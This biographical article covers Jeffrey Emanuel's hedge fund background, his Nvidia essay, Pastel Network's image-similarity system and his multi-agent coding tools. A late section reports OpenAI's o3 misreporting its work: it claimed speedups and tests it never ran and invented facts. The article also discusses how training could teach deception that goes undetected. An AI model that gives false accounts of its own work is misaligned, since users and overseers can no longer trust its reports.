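# Jeffrey Emanuel, hedge fund analyst, crypto founder and AI tool builder

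## Emanuel's education and hedge fund work, from interviews and his own account

Jeffrey Emanuel is an American investment analyst who later founded a blockchain company and wrote software that runs on AI models. He became widely known in January 2025 for "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", an essay of nearly 12,000 words. He argued that investors were paying too much for shares in Nvidia, the leading seller of chips for AI. He posted the essay early on Saturday 25 January. The following Monday, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had previously lost in a single day.

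Emanuel dates his interest in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, to 1998. He studied mathematics at Reed College in Portland, Oregon, and then worked for several investment funds until 2021, when he left Wall Street for his blockchain company, Pastel Network. He was 42 when the Nvidia essay came out.

Almost all the information about Emanuel's education and hedge fund work comes from Emanuel himself. The fullest account is a profile that the financial news site MarketWatch ran on 31 January 2025 after interviewing him. Awesome Capital's blog post *Blogger who helped spark Nvidia's $600 billion stock collapse* (2025) and *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, on the chip industry website SemiWiki, contain the same text.

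### What an analyst at a long/short fund does

A long/short hedge fund is a private fund that buys shares it expects to rise and bets against shares it expects to fall. Its analysts look for companies whose shares are mispriced, then try to persuade whoever controls the money to trade on their findings. Some analysts stay with one industry for years, while a generalist may study a railway one month and a chipmaker the next.

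The work starts with a forecast of earnings. Suppose an analyst expects a company to sell 10 million machines next year at $500 each, for $5 billion of revenue. If a fifth of that remains after all costs and taxes, the profit is $1 billion, and with 200 million shares the company earns $5 a share. Every one of those inputs is open to dispute, and analysts spend most of their time on them, reading company accounts, talking to customers and suppliers, and paying for calls with people who know the industry. Emanuel has a low opinion of these calls. He told MarketWatch that bank analysts defend their views of Nvidia by saying that they talk to industry experts, which he compared to "asking the barber if you need a haircut".

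Next the analyst chooses an earnings multiple, or P/E ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. If similar companies trade at 20 times earnings, $5 of earnings per share supports a price of $100. If the shares trade at $140 instead, other investors either expect earnings of $7 or expect $5 and are willing to pay 28 times that. The analyst has to work out which it is and why those investors are wrong, because the gap quite often comes from a mistake in the analyst's spreadsheet.

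If the analyst still believes the shares are worth $100, they would propose a short sale. The fund borrows a share, sells it for $140, buys it back if the price falls to $100, returns it to the lender and keeps $40, less the lender's fee. But if the price doubles to $280, the fund is down $140 a share. Its potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising, whereas a buyer can lose only what the shares cost. Short sellers can also be right about a company and lose money, if the price first climbs far enough to force them out of the position.

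Funds reduce some of this danger by pairing trades. If a fund owns $1 million of one chipmaker and is short $1 million of another, a rise or fall in chip shares as a whole doesn't affect it much. It profits if the first stock does better than the second, which is what the analyst's research is supposed to predict.

The last step is the pitch, which covers what to buy or short, what it is worth, what will make other investors change their minds, and what could go wrong. Hedge funds keep their pitches private, but investors post similar ones for each other to criticise on Value Investors Club, a website where Emanuel also posted his essay. One example is *NVIDIA Corp*, an earlier bearish write-up on the site with no known connection to him. It contrasted solid businesses at 20 times earnings with stocks at 55 times whose fundamentals were getting worse, and then compared Nvidia with its own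 past. In 2002, Nvidia's earnings and valuation had peaked later than those of other companies in the technology bubble, and the author saw the same pattern forming again. The author admitted that such comparisons are risky and asked readers for reasons why this time might be different.

### How long profits last

Someone who pays 20 times earnings is paying for profits many years ahead, so the right multiple depends on how long the profits will last and how fast they will grow. Emanuel applied this reasoning to Nvidia in an interview with MarketWatch, and those remarks show his background as a hedge fund analyst more clearly than anything else in the interview. If a company will earn outsized returns for only a couple of years, he said, "you don't apply a multiple", and certainly not one of 30.

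Given his premise, the arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a company earns $10 a share in each of the next two years and pays all of it out to shareholders. From the third year it earns only $4, and at the end of the second year buyers will pay 15 times that, or $60, for a share. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year should then pay

10/1.1 + 10/1.1² + 60/1.1² ≈ $67

which is less than 7 times the coming year's earnings. An analyst who put a multiple of 30 on the $10 would arrive at $300. For $300 to be a fair price on the same terms, the $10 would have to grow by about 6.7 percent a year for ever. So the two valuations differ by a factor of more than four, although both analysts agree on what the company will earn next year. Whether Nvidia's profits really were so short-lived is another matter, and no formula settles it.

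Nvidia's actual multiple was well above 30 by at least one measure. *Looking Beyond NVIDIA* (2025), from the investment firm Dimensional, put it at 51 on 28 January 2025, the day after the crash, compared with 28 for the S&P 500. Emanuel may have had forecast earnings in mind, which give a lower figure for a growing company. A share at 51 times last year's earnings is at 30 times next year's if earnings rise by 70 percent.

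An analyst forecasting Nvidia's earnings also needs some idea of what its customers do with the chips. Many of them build or run large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can write, answer questions and produce code. An LLM is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values. Training sets those values by running the program on vast amounts of text, which takes many chips. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and the computing it needs grows with the number of people who use the model and how much they ask of it. A cheaper way to train models therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer chip sales. The analyst also has to estimate demand for inference, which may grow if models cost less to run.

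### Millennium, Balyasny and the missing dates

MarketWatch named two of Emanuel's employers, Millennium Management and Balyasny Asset Management, and described both as among the biggest multi-manager hedge funds. A multi-manager fund divides its money among many separate teams. Each team has a portfolio manager who decides what to buy and short, usually with a few analysts doing the research. The firm's central managers set risk limits and move money away from teams with losses.

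MarketWatch described Emanuel as an analyst. At a multi-manager firm like his, analysts propose trades, portfolio managers decide on them, and the gains and losses are recorded under the manager's name. An analyst can later become a portfolio manager. Odds On Open's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) interviews Doug Garber about life inside these firms; he worked as an analyst at Citadel, another multi-manager firm, and as a senior portfolio manager at Millennium. Nothing in the MarketWatch profile suggests that Emanuel ever ran his own portfolio.

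These are also big organisations in which one analyst leaves little trace. Even a new fund can be large. Bobby Jain launched his own after seven years as co-chief investment officer of Millennium, and the following year the host of Capital Allocators' podcast interview *Bobby Jain* put it at about $6 billion and more than 350 employees.

MarketWatch did not say when Emanuel attended Reed College, when he joined or left either firm, which industries he followed, which other funds he worked for, or how his ideas turned out. The only clear date in his finance career is its end in 2021, and even that is slightly uncertain. SemiWiki's longer copy of the profile mentions contract work as an investment analyst "on the side" at some time before the essay, which could have been before or after he left Wall Street.

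### How Emanuel describes himself

Near the start of the essay, in the copy saved on Readwise, Emanuel says he is giving his background to establish his "bona fides" as someone who can discuss Nvidia without seeming "hopelessly naive to either technologists or professional investors". He grants that many people know the mathematics and science better than he does, and that others are better at long/short investing, but he doubts that many are as close as he is to "the middle of the Venn diagram" of the two fields. He adds that when he meets friends and former colleagues from hedge funds, the conversation soon turns to Nvidia and they want his opinion.

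Emanuel's claim to be unusually placed between two fields is fairly restrained self-promotion, and it agrees with what MarketWatch reported. It is also hard to test, because it has no obvious measure like an investor's returns or a mathematician's theorems. The best evidence for it is probably his essay, where a reader who knows chips or accounting can judge whether he does too.

Emanuel's interest in neural networks is the oldest item in his biography and the least documented. MarketWatch reported that he had been "obsessed" with them since 1998, when he was about 15, and called him an early adopter of both crypto and AI. This is entirely possible, since neural networks already had a long research literature that a teenager who liked mathematics could have found. The profile supports the statement that he was following the subject long before it was fashionable, but it cites no coursework,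 papers or programs from those years. His later public code is better evidence of how much he understood at any given date than his memory is.

### Who else vouches for him

Others described Emanuel in similar terms that week. Simon Willison (2025) credited him with a "rare combination of experience in both computer science and investment analysis" in *27th January 2025*, a page of his link blog. Bankless (2025) called him an "investor-technologist" in *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock*, the page for a podcast episode of 28 January. Three days later, Shaughnessy and Pondering Durian (2025) introduced him on their podcast, in *Jeffrey Emanuel*, as the founder of Pastel Network and the author of a viral essay.

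All three appeared after the essay, with its paragraph of credentials, had begun to circulate, and none cites a former employer or a document. So they and MarketWatch don't count as four independent sources. Willison's opinion carries some weight on technical matters, because he is a programmer who often writes about LLMs and he had read the argument he was praising, but he had no obvious source for the hedge fund years other than Emanuel.

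Zonebourse's *Jeff Emanuel*, a directory entry on a French financial site, lists only one post, chief executive of Pastel Network from December 2021, and no education or earlier jobs. These omissions are weak evidence about his background, because directories of this kind cover company executives, and a hedge fund analyst isn't one.

MarketWatch did check one of Emanuel's claims, though not one about his career. He had told the reporter that "every single bank" had a very bullish buy rating on Nvidia. On the morning of 31 January, 61 of the 67 analysts covering the stock rated it a buy and six, including Deutsche Bank's, rated it a hold. He was right that analysts were generally bullish, but he exaggerated how widely they agreed. It is reasonable to allow for roughly the same degree of exaggeration in his looser statements about himself, such as those about his obsession or early adopting.

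Emanuel very likely did work at Millennium and Balyasny, even without a document to confirm it. They are two of the best-known firms in the business, and he named them to an audience full of hedge fund staff, some of whom were paying for his time that same week. Former colleagues could have quickly exposed a false claim.

Emanuel has no public track record from his hedge fund years by which to judge his ability as an investor. Large investment managers in the United States must disclose their shareholdings every quarter, but these filings cover the whole firm, leave out short positions and don't identify the analyst behind a trade. A signed stock pitch from before 2021 would be better evidence than any of the descriptions from January 2025, because anyone could compare a dated forecast with what the shares did next. MarketWatch mentioned no such pitch, and members of Value Investors Club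 write under pseudonyms, so any pitch he posted there might not be traceable to him.

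## Pastel Network in company documents and a patent

Pastel Network is documented much more fully than Emanuel's hedge fund years. The sources include press releases, technical pages, published code and a patent, but most of the written descriptions come from the company or from people with a financial stake in it.

Pastel was a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers add entries in blocks, and each block contains a code computed from the previous block, so anyone who altered an old entry would have a copy that no longer matched the others. A non-fungible token (NFT) is a blockchain entry that records ownership of a particular digital item. Unlike bitcoins, NFTs typically aren't interchangeable. *NFTs Primer and Outlook* (2022) gives the example of CryptoKitties, digital cats that each have their own "DNA".

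### Why a hash misses a near-copy

An NFT can record who owns a picture, but nothing stops somebody from altering the picture slightly and selling it under a new token. Computers usually tell files apart by their hashes, which are short codes that a fixed formula computes from the files' contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but if one pixel changes, the new hash has no visible relation to the old one. Entrepreneur gives the example of a thief who changes a single pixel in a picture of a green plant and resells it on another platform. The plant looks the same to buyers, but a system that looks for exact matches treats the altered copy as a different image.

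Pastel Network's *Truly Distributed Storage* wrongly states that a copied image gets a completely different hash on re-upload "even though the file is identical". Identical files have the same hash, so hashing catches only exact copies. Pastel mainly wanted to detect altered copies, which required a description of how an image looks.

### Who founded Pastel, and when

Pastel grew out of Animecoin, a 2014 cryptocurrency based on modified Bitcoin code. In a press release of 2 March 2021, Pastel Network (2021) described itself as a fork of that project, meaning that its developers took the existing code in their own direction. The release named Emanuel as founder and quoted him as saying development had been continuous since 2018. It also announced that PSL, Pastel's currency, would start trading on the Bitcoin.com exchange three days later.

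Zonebourse's founding year of 2021 is too late for the project, although it may be right for a legal entity. The directory lists Emanuel as chief executive from December 2021, nine months after the release that identified him as the founder. Most likely the work began in 2018 and Emanuel made it his main job in 2021, after leaving Wall Street. If so, he spent about three years building Pastel while still working for investment funds, though the release doesn't show how he divided his time.

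The other founder, Anthony Georgiades, was chief operating officer when Lamperti (2021) interviewed him that November for *Meet the platform bringing sustainability, reliability and security to digital assets trading*. Pastel was still in beta. Georgiades was also a general partner at Innovating Capital, a technology fund. According to the March release, the fund and other blockchain investors had invested more than $3 million in Pastel after the fork.

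Georgiades gives a different account of Pastel's origin in Decential's *Anthony Georgiades Once Thought Ethereum Was "Fluff"*. He says that Innovating Capital looked for companies working on NFT storage and authentication, found none worth investing in, and decided to incubate Pastel itself. The article doesn't mention Emanuel. The two accounts are compatible if Emanuel started the software and the fund turned it into a company, but each man emphasises his own side's role.

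### How Sense scores an image

Sense was Pastel's near-duplicate detector. It first ran an image through five neural networks that other researchers had trained to recognise what is in a photograph. Each network would normally finish by choosing a category, such as a breed of dog. Sense instead took the numbers from the layer just before that choice, which summarise what the network has detected, and joined the five lists into one fingerprint vector. Pastel Network's *Sense Basics* gives the vector's length as 10,048 numbers, while *Truly Distributed Storage* gives around 8,000, perhaps because it describes a different version.

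Sense then compares the new vector with those of all registered images. In an invented example with five numbers per image, the candidate is (5, 1, 2, 8, 4), and the database holds A = (4, 0, 2, 6, 3) and B = (5, 4, 2, 3, 1).

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting each list's average from its entries turns the candidate into (1, −3, −2, 4, 0) and A into (1, −3, −1, 3, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 24. The squared entries add up to 30 for the candidate and 20 for A, so the correlation is 24/√(30 × 20), or 0.98. The same steps for B give 1/√(30 × 10), or 0.06.

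Spearman correlation does this with ranks instead of values. The candidate's entries and A's both have the ranks 4, 1, 2, 5, 3, where 1 is the lowest.

| Stored image | Pearson | Spearman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The candidate is almost certainly a version of A. Pastel Network's *Sense Overview* uses a scale from 0 percent (identical to an existing NFT) to 100 percent (unlike any known one). On that scale, a score based only on this average would be about 1 percent.

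The full score also includes what Pastel called the Pearson Gain, which measures how far the best match stands out from the rest. In the company's example, the best match among 10,000 stored images has a correlation of 86 percent and the runner-up 65 percent, a gain of 86/65 − 1, or 32 percent. This helps with images in a common style, which may moderately resemble hundreds of others, whereas a copy usually has one outstanding match. Pastel also made artificial near-copies and trained two classifiers, one based on decision trees and one neural network, to distinguish them from originals. The final score averages the results.

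In Pastel's three published demonstrations, a stretched copy scored 8.7 percent, a copy reduced to its outlines about 15 percent, and a copy with random noise about 29 percent. A person would recognise all three as copies, and Sense gave them all low scores, which is particularly impressive for the outline version. But the company picked the examples, and *Sense Basics* gives no error rate. Someone trying to fool the system could also look for alterations that its developers hadn't thought of.

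Sense could also handle only a limited number of images, because each computer running it had to keep every fingerprint in memory. Pastel put the limit at several hundred thousand images. At 8 bytes per number, 300,000 fingerprints take up about 24 gigabytes. The company proposed splitting the database among many machines to reach millions.

A high score also doesn't show that the seller made the picture. Pastel acknowledged that the first person to register the Mona Lisa would qualify as "Rare to Pastel", and added a reverse image search to catch pictures already on the internet. Its policy on copies seems to have varied. In the 2021 release, Pastel promised to keep near-duplicates out of the system, but according to *Sense Basics*, anyone could register one, and it would get a poor score.

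### Hoeffding's D

Pearson correlation can completely miss a relation that isn't a straight line. For example, if x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = x², then y = 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. Here x determines y exactly, but the Pearson correlation is 0 because y falls on the left by as much as it rises on the right. Spearman correlation is 0 for the same reason.

Hoeffding's D, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, tests for any kind of dependence between two quantities. It compares how often both are low together with how often that would happen if they were unrelated. Here three of the five points have x at or below 0, and one has y at or below 0. If x and y were unrelated, 3/5 × 1/5, or 12 percent of points, should meet both conditions, but 20 percent do. D combines such gaps over all the points and corrects for those expected by chance.

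With only five points, the correction cancels the whole signal. The biostatistician Frank Harrell uses these same five points in the documentation for his D program and gets a D of 0. SAS's *Examples of using the Hoeffding D statistic* (2021) repeats the test with 41 points along a similar curve, where Pearson is still 0 but D is not. A fingerprint vector has thousands of entries, so Sense has enough data.

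Repeated values might be a problem, since they lower D. According to SAS, a list with many duplicates can have a D below 1 even when compared with itself. Sense's fingerprints contain many exact zeros. Pastel allowed for this, intentionally or not, by measuring the combined similarity against the maximum for two identical images.

Sense almost certainly used Hoeffding's D in 2021. Pastel's published code from August of that year, listed on pkg.go.dev as *dupedetection* (2021), includes a function called HoeffdingD and several thresholds for it, though *Sense Basics* mentions only unnamed measures of "statistical dependency". The *dupedetection* package is missing from the latest version of the code, so later versions of Sense may have worked differently.

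Emanuel probably chose the measure. In a post about his own code library, reproduced in *Show HN* (2023), he called Hoeffding's D "my favorite measure of statistical dependency" and complained that it was slow to compute. In his description of the library, GitHub's *Fast Vector Similarity Library*, he recommends D for unknown or unconventional relations. Three of the library's five measures also appear in Pastel's 2021 code. He had tried to add a fourth, HSIC, but couldn't make it fast enough.

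Other people wrote some of the software. A freelancer says on their Contra page that they converted Pastel's image-similarity code from Python to Go, the language of the 2021 package.

### The patent

Emanuel is the inventor of *System and method for authentication of rareness of a digital asset* (2024), US patent 12,393,751. Pastel Growth Fund LLC of Greenwich, Connecticut, filed the application on 27 January 2023 and owns the patent, which the US patent office granted in August 2025.

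The first of its 28 claims covers a two-stage search. Neural networks turn an image into a vector, as in Sense. The system then computes the vector's dot product with every registered vector by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. It scales these products to a range from no similarity to identical and keeps a fixed number of the closest matches. It then applies a second test, for "deviation from independence", to those matches and judges rareness from both sets of results.

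The five-number example shows why a second test is useful. The candidate's dot product is 84 with A and 61 with B. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, a common way of scaling, turns these into 0.99 and 0.78. Image B is unrelated but still scores fairly high because none of the numbers is negative. A stricter test would separate A and B more clearly, but running it on the whole database could take far too long. For vectors of 10,048 numbers, a dot product needs about 10,000 multiplications, while a simple program for Hoeffding's D compares every entry with every other, which takes around 100 million comparisons. Hoeffding's D fits the wording of Claim 1, although the claim doesn't name it.

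A competitor would generally have to carry out every step to infringe the claim, so a detector that stopped after the dot products would fall outside it. The patent is good evidence that Emanuel devised this method, but not that it sells or outperforms its rivals, because patent examiners decide whether a method is new and not obvious and don't check those things.

### Cascade and the inference service

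Many NFTs contain only a link to a picture on somebody else's server, so the owner may be left with a dead link if the server shuts down. Cascade, Pastel's storage service, kept the file itself in redundant pieces on SuperNodes, the computers that ran the network's services. Suppose a file consists of the numbers 7 and 5, and three machines store 7, 5 and their sum, 12. If any one machine fails, its number can be worked out from the other two. Cascade used a more elaborate version of this method, and the network would rebuild lost pieces on other machines. Pastel's slogan was "pay once, store forever", though this depends on enough people continuing to run SuperNodes. Pastel Network's *Revolutionizing Borderless Web3 Infrastructure* lists Sense, Cascade and an inference service, which gave users access to LLMs through the same network.

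### How many people used it

The available usage figures come from Georgiades, who was both an executive of Pastel and a partner in the fund behind it. He told Decential, probably in 2024, that 139 SuperNodes had processed over 2,000 Sense requests and over 14,000 Cascade requests. These numbers are small, even though he had reason to quote the best ones he had. In 2021 Lamperti had reported that tens of thousands of collectors and creators were testing the platform, which would mean less than one Sense request per tester.

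Decential also says the Sense and Cascade services helped Pastel process over 1.5 million transactions. Either each request to them produced more than 90 transactions, or most of the transactions had nothing to do with either service.

Meanwhile, the NFT market that Sense was meant for had collapsed. Asplund reports in *Duncan Cock Foster, co-founder of Nifty Gateway, on NFTs as luxury goods* that average weekly trading on OpenSea, a large NFT marketplace, fell from $1.4 billion in 2022 to less than $20 million as of 2025. The collapse also weakened Pastel's case for its currency, PSL. The 2021 release had predicted that PSL would become scarcer and more valuable because the network destroyed the fees from NFT sales, but there are few fees to destroy when few NFTs sell. These figures don't include a price for PSL, so they can't show what investors made or lost.

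### Lumera Protocol

By mid-May 2025 Pastel Network had announced that it would become Lumera Protocol, a new blockchain with the same three services. Georgiades had complained to Decential that Pastel was "on an island" and hard for outsiders to reach. Lumera used software that lets separate blockchains exchange tokens and data.

Holders of PSL could convert their coins into a new token, LUME. Pastel Network's *PSL Snapshot for Lumera Protocol (LUME) Conversion* scheduled a trial count of balances for 24 May and the final count for 7 June. Only coins at publicly visible addresses qualified. Owners with PSL on an exchange, or at an address that hid its balance, had to move it in time to convert it.

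Pastel had expected the new network to be running by late in the second quarter, but Lumera Protocol didn't announce the launch until 10 September. It reported over 50 SuperNodes, compared with Pastel's earlier 139. In October, Crowdfund Insider's *Lumera Hub Debuts; Serves as Lumera Gateway* covered the launch of Cascade on the new network and a new website for using the services. These reports are too early to show whether Lumera found users in 2026.

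Georgiades was Lumera's chief executive by then, and both announcements quote him. Neither mentions Emanuel, so they don't show whether he has had any role in Lumera.

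## Emanuel's software tools in the public code

Emanuel publishes his code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under the name Dicklesworthstone. Apart from Pastel's AI services, his LLM projects before the Nvidia essay of January 2025 mostly turned scans and recordings into readable text. Since then he has mostly written tools for running many coding agents at once. These agents are LLMs that read, write and run code in a project with little human input.

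### Scanned books and YouTube videos

One of Emanuel's earliest LLM projects corrects text extracted from scanned pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into text, but it makes mistakes, such as reading "rn" as "m". Emanuel's program uses an LLM to correct the output of Tesseract, a free OCR program. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *awesome-llama* dates the project to 26 July 2023.

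In a *Show HN* post of August 2024, Emanuel recalled that running a whole book through GPT-4 had been far too expensive a year earlier, so he had used Llama 2, which was free to run on an ordinary computer but very slow. By the time of the post, small models from OpenAI and Anthropic could process his sample document in a minute or two for "a rounding error in terms of cost". He had therefore seen the price of inference fall sharply in his own work before he wrote about Nvidia. He also used more inference as the price fell, since he could now afford to send every piece of a document through several prompts.

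The bulk YouTube transcriber followed on 12 November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Bulk Transcribe Youtube Videos from Playlists*. It downloads the audio of every video in a playlist, skips the stretches without speech and runs the rest through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper builds its text a piece at a time, and the program has it keep the ten most likely versions at each step because the best guess for one word can look wrong once the next few are added.

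Each segment of the transcript has start and end times and an average log probability, which measures confidence in the text. If Whisper gives three word pieces probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their natural logarithms are about −0.11, −0.11 and −1.20. The average is −0.47, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.62 per piece. Somebody should check segments with a low average against the recording.

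### From speech to an edited document

Emanuel built YouTube Transcript Optimizer, a paid side project, to turn transcripts into proper documents, since even an accurate transcript can be unpleasant to read. He later published the Nvidia essay on its website. In a comment about the service, he said he was also working on a version for documents. This was very likely fixmydocuments.com, which he announced in a *Show HN* thread in December 2024.

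On the programmers' forum Hacker News, where Emanuel posts as eigenvalue, he explained that raw speech contains run-on sentences, filler words and plain errors. His tool first transforms it into an "optimized document", which can differ a great deal from the transcript, and then writes quizzes from the document. He gave a more detailed description of the OCR tool, and the transcript tool probably works in much the same way:

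1. The program splits the text into small chunks and sends them to the LLM at the same time.
2. A first prompt asks the model to correct the errors in a chunk.
3. A second prompt takes the corrected chunk and asks for formatting, such as headings.
4. The program joins the finished chunks in their original order.

If a speaker said "so um the court costs like twenty no sorry twelve pounds an hour", the first pass might turn it into "The court costs £12 an hour." That reads better, but the model had to choose which number the speaker meant, and a reader of the document can't tell that there was any doubt. The model also processes only one chunk at a time, so it may spell a name one way on page 3 and another on page 30.

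Emanuel reported that nearly all his attempts to improve the OCR results with hand-written rules made them worse. Clearer prompts helped, and so did giving the model one job per pass. The 2023 version needed complicated code to catch text that the model invented, but he found the 2024 models good enough that he could drop most of it.

YouTube Transcript Optimizer's home page, *Transform YourYouTube Content*, promised better accuracy than YouTube's own captions. Emanuel was selling mainly to video creators, and suggested that they post the documents on their own websites to attract visitors from search engines. One reader of eigenvalue's thread calculated that a three-hour video could cost $30, and Emanuel replied that he was considering a discount for long videos. In a *Show HN* thread that got only three points, the founder of a similar service warned him that YouTube had blocked hers as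 soon as it attracted traffic. Emanuel was already having some similar trouble and planned to keep several download methods in reserve.

### Mail for coding agents

The later tools rely on products that didn't exist when Emanuel wrote the essay. His MCP Agent Mail connects agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Codex CLI, which OpenAI released that April. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting LLMs to other software.

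If two agents sharing a project folder read the same file and both rewrite it, the second may wipe out the first one's changes. PyPI's *mcp agent mail* describes Emanuel's remedy as a "mail-like layer" in which every agent has an identity, an inbox and an outbox, and can reserve files. The instructions behind the project, preserved in Glama's *Original prompt*, give RedCat as a sample agent name and call for a directory where agents can look up what the others are doing.

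Suppose an agent called RedCat is about to rewrite login.py. It reserves the file for a limited time, so that the reservation will expire even if RedCat crashes. A second agent, BlueFox, checks the reservations before it edits anything, finds RedCat's, and either picks other work or messages RedCat.

In the early version that Glama's *mcp-agent-mail* documents, the server saves every message as a text file in Git, a system that preserves all earlier versions of a project's files, so a person can later reconstruct what the agents told each other. It also indexes the messages in SQLite, a small database, so that agents can search them quickly. The server names each reservation record after a hash of the file's location, so two agents that claim the same file always arrive at the same record.

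The reservations are only advisory, so BlueFox can still edit login.py. They work as long as the agents follow their instructions. Agents often stop doing so after a long session, when the software compresses the conversation to fit the model's limits. In *Jeff Teaches*, Emanuel complains that his agents then "go rogue and act like wild animals" unless they reread the project's rules. *Jeff Teaches* combines his posts with commentary that other people wrote in his voice, so only the posts are evidence of what he thinks. He also wrote a guard that blocks destructive commands.

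### Which task comes first

Agents that can talk to each other still need to divide up the work. Emanuel uses beads for this, which are small task records linked by the order in which the tasks must be done. The programmer Steve Yegge created the format. Emanuel's beads_rust creates and updates the records, and beads_viewer identifies which task to do next. He says his complex plans start with 200 to 500 beads.

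A website for booking tennis courts might need six:

| Task | Must wait for | Tasks that wait for it, directly or not | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Log-in page | database | 2 | 3 |
| Booking page | database | 2 | 3 |
| Confirmation emails | log-in page, booking page | 1 | 2 |
| Help text | nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Final test | emails, help text | 0 | 1 |

Only the database and the help text are ready at the start. The database is the better choice for the first free agent, because four tasks depend on it and two of them can start as soon as it is finished. Finishing the help text makes no other task ready, since the final test also depends on the emails.

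The last column follows the rule in *Beads Viewer*, which measures how long a chain of work depends on a task:

Impact(v) = 1 + max Impact(u), over all tasks u that depend on v

Nothing depends on the final test, so its impact is 1. The emails get 1 + 1 = 2, the log-in page 3 and the database 4. If each task takes an hour, two agents can finish the site in four hours. They do the database and the help text in the first hour, the two pages in the second, the emails in the third and the test in the fourth. More agents wouldn't save any time, because four of the tasks have to happen one after another.

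dsebastien, in *beads viewer*, counts nine such measures in the program. They include PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages, and betweenness, which picks out tasks that sit between many others. The later version in Docs.rs' *beads_viewer_rust* can output its results as data for agents as well as on a screen for people. For six tasks a simple count is plenty, and it may well be enough for 500. All nine measures also depend on correct links. If the booking page really needs the log-in page and nobody recorded that, an agent may start it too early whichever measure it uses.

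### Planning, building and reviewing

Emanuel says he spends 90 percent of his time and energy on planning, and calls the rest "machine tending". He tells a model what he wants to achieve without prescribing how, because he thinks models now plan better than people do, at least when other models will carry out the plan. He then asks several leading models to improve the result. Once he is satisfied, he switches to detailed instructions, having a model turn the plan into beads that an agent can follow without knowing anything else about the project. He compares the agent to a short-order cook, who works from the ticket and doesn't need to know how to bake a pie.

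For the building stage, he described starting four or five copies of Codex in one folder and telling them to read the project's rules, introduce themselves by Agent Mail and divide up the remaining tasks. *Part Two* of an online guide to the method lists costs that include $40 to $56 a month for a rented server, $200 each for one to five Claude Max subscriptions and $200 for a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The cheapest version costs about $440 a month.

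Emanuel then has a model reread its new code with "fresh eyes" and has agents check each other's work. In another routine, he has about five copies of Google's Gemini look for bugs, then replaces them with five new copies, repeating this until a round finds nothing. He ran around 100 passes with one version of Gemini and says they found many problems across his projects.

Starting a new copy makes sense because it has no memory of approving the code. But five copies of the same model probably miss many of the same bugs, so a clean round from them is weaker evidence than one from five independent reviewers. Reviewers that can edit the code may also add bugs.

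### o3 and the 87 bugs

Emanuel's published views on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, came from using coding models. He complained that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, was "lying through its teeth" about its own work. By his account, it constantly announced huge speed gains for code it hadn't tried to run and made false claims about testing. He argued that the most useful step for safety would be a "massive emphasis" on honesty in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results. He said that misleading somebody should be like "touching a hot stove" for the model.

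Many other people had the same trouble with o3, and the blogger thezvi collected their reports in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. Peter Wildeford caught it inventing facts three times in about ten hours of use, once in an email he had asked it to draft. When another user was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds.

But thezvi also gives a reason to doubt Emanuel's remedy. Trainers can punish only the deceptions they detect, so a model may learn to deceive them in ways they can't detect. This is less of a problem for claims that a grader can check. A grader can compare "I ran the tests" with the log of commands, and can time the code to check "it's twice as fast". Emanuel's proposal therefore looks most workable for the kind of false claim that annoyed him. It would be much harder to apply to a model's account of its own reasons, because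 there is no log to compare it with.

OpenAI later tried a different approach, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest*. A model gives its answer and then a separate confession, which the trainers score only for honesty, so admitting that it cheated doesn't count against it. Emanuel had similarly distinguished between doing something wrong and lying about it, and thought the lie was worse.

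He is less strict about what people tell models. One of his review prompts begins "I know for a fact that there are at least 87 serious bugs" and ends with "I believe in you." He has no evidence for the number. He compared the prompt to Senator Joseph McCarthy waving a list of supposed communists in the government that he never showed to anyone. Emanuel called the prompt "somewhat cruel" to the model, but said an agent that believes in the bugs will keep going until it finds them.

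This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about o3. If the project has only 12 bugs, an honest agent would have to find them and tell its user that he is wrong about the other 75. An agent that is too eager to please, the kind he was worried about, might pad the list or "fix" code that already worked. Automated tests should catch some of the damage, and Emanuel mentions a project with more than 18,000 of them. They catch less if the same agents wrote both the code and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

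### Stars, users and critics

GitHub users can star a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it publicly. An incomplete list from April 2026 showed about 7,800 stars across 29 of Emanuel's repositories. That is a lot of attention for one programmer, but people can star a project without running it, and stars don't measure the quality of the code.

Emanuel's OCR tool had 3,011 stars in November 2026, but only 11 people had reported a problem or asked a question through its issue page in more than three years. Either it works very well or most people who starred it never used it much. Ecosyste.ms recorded just 44 new stars in the past year. Emanuel was still maintaining the tool, with the latest update on 1 November. His name is on 69 of its 71 recorded changes.

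Agent Mail looks similar. In May 2026, beam's *Dicklesworthstone/mcp_agent_mail* showed about 1,900 stars, 199 copies by other users and a change within the previous five days, but only two contributors. Anyone who builds on these tools relies heavily on Emanuel to keep them working.

Some people outside his projects have adopted his ideas. Playbooks' *mcp mail mcp server* lists another developer's mail system for agents, with the same identities, inboxes and file reservations as his. *The Flywheel Planning Playbook* turns his posts into a step-by-step guide. Emanuel says that at least ten strangers have reported results like his. This is decent evidence that others can follow the method, but people with good results are more likely to write to its inventor. At least one person told him that the approach produced "just buggy code", and he answered that it needs a good foundation, including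 planning documents. That may be true, but no result could count against the method if every failure is blamed on planning.

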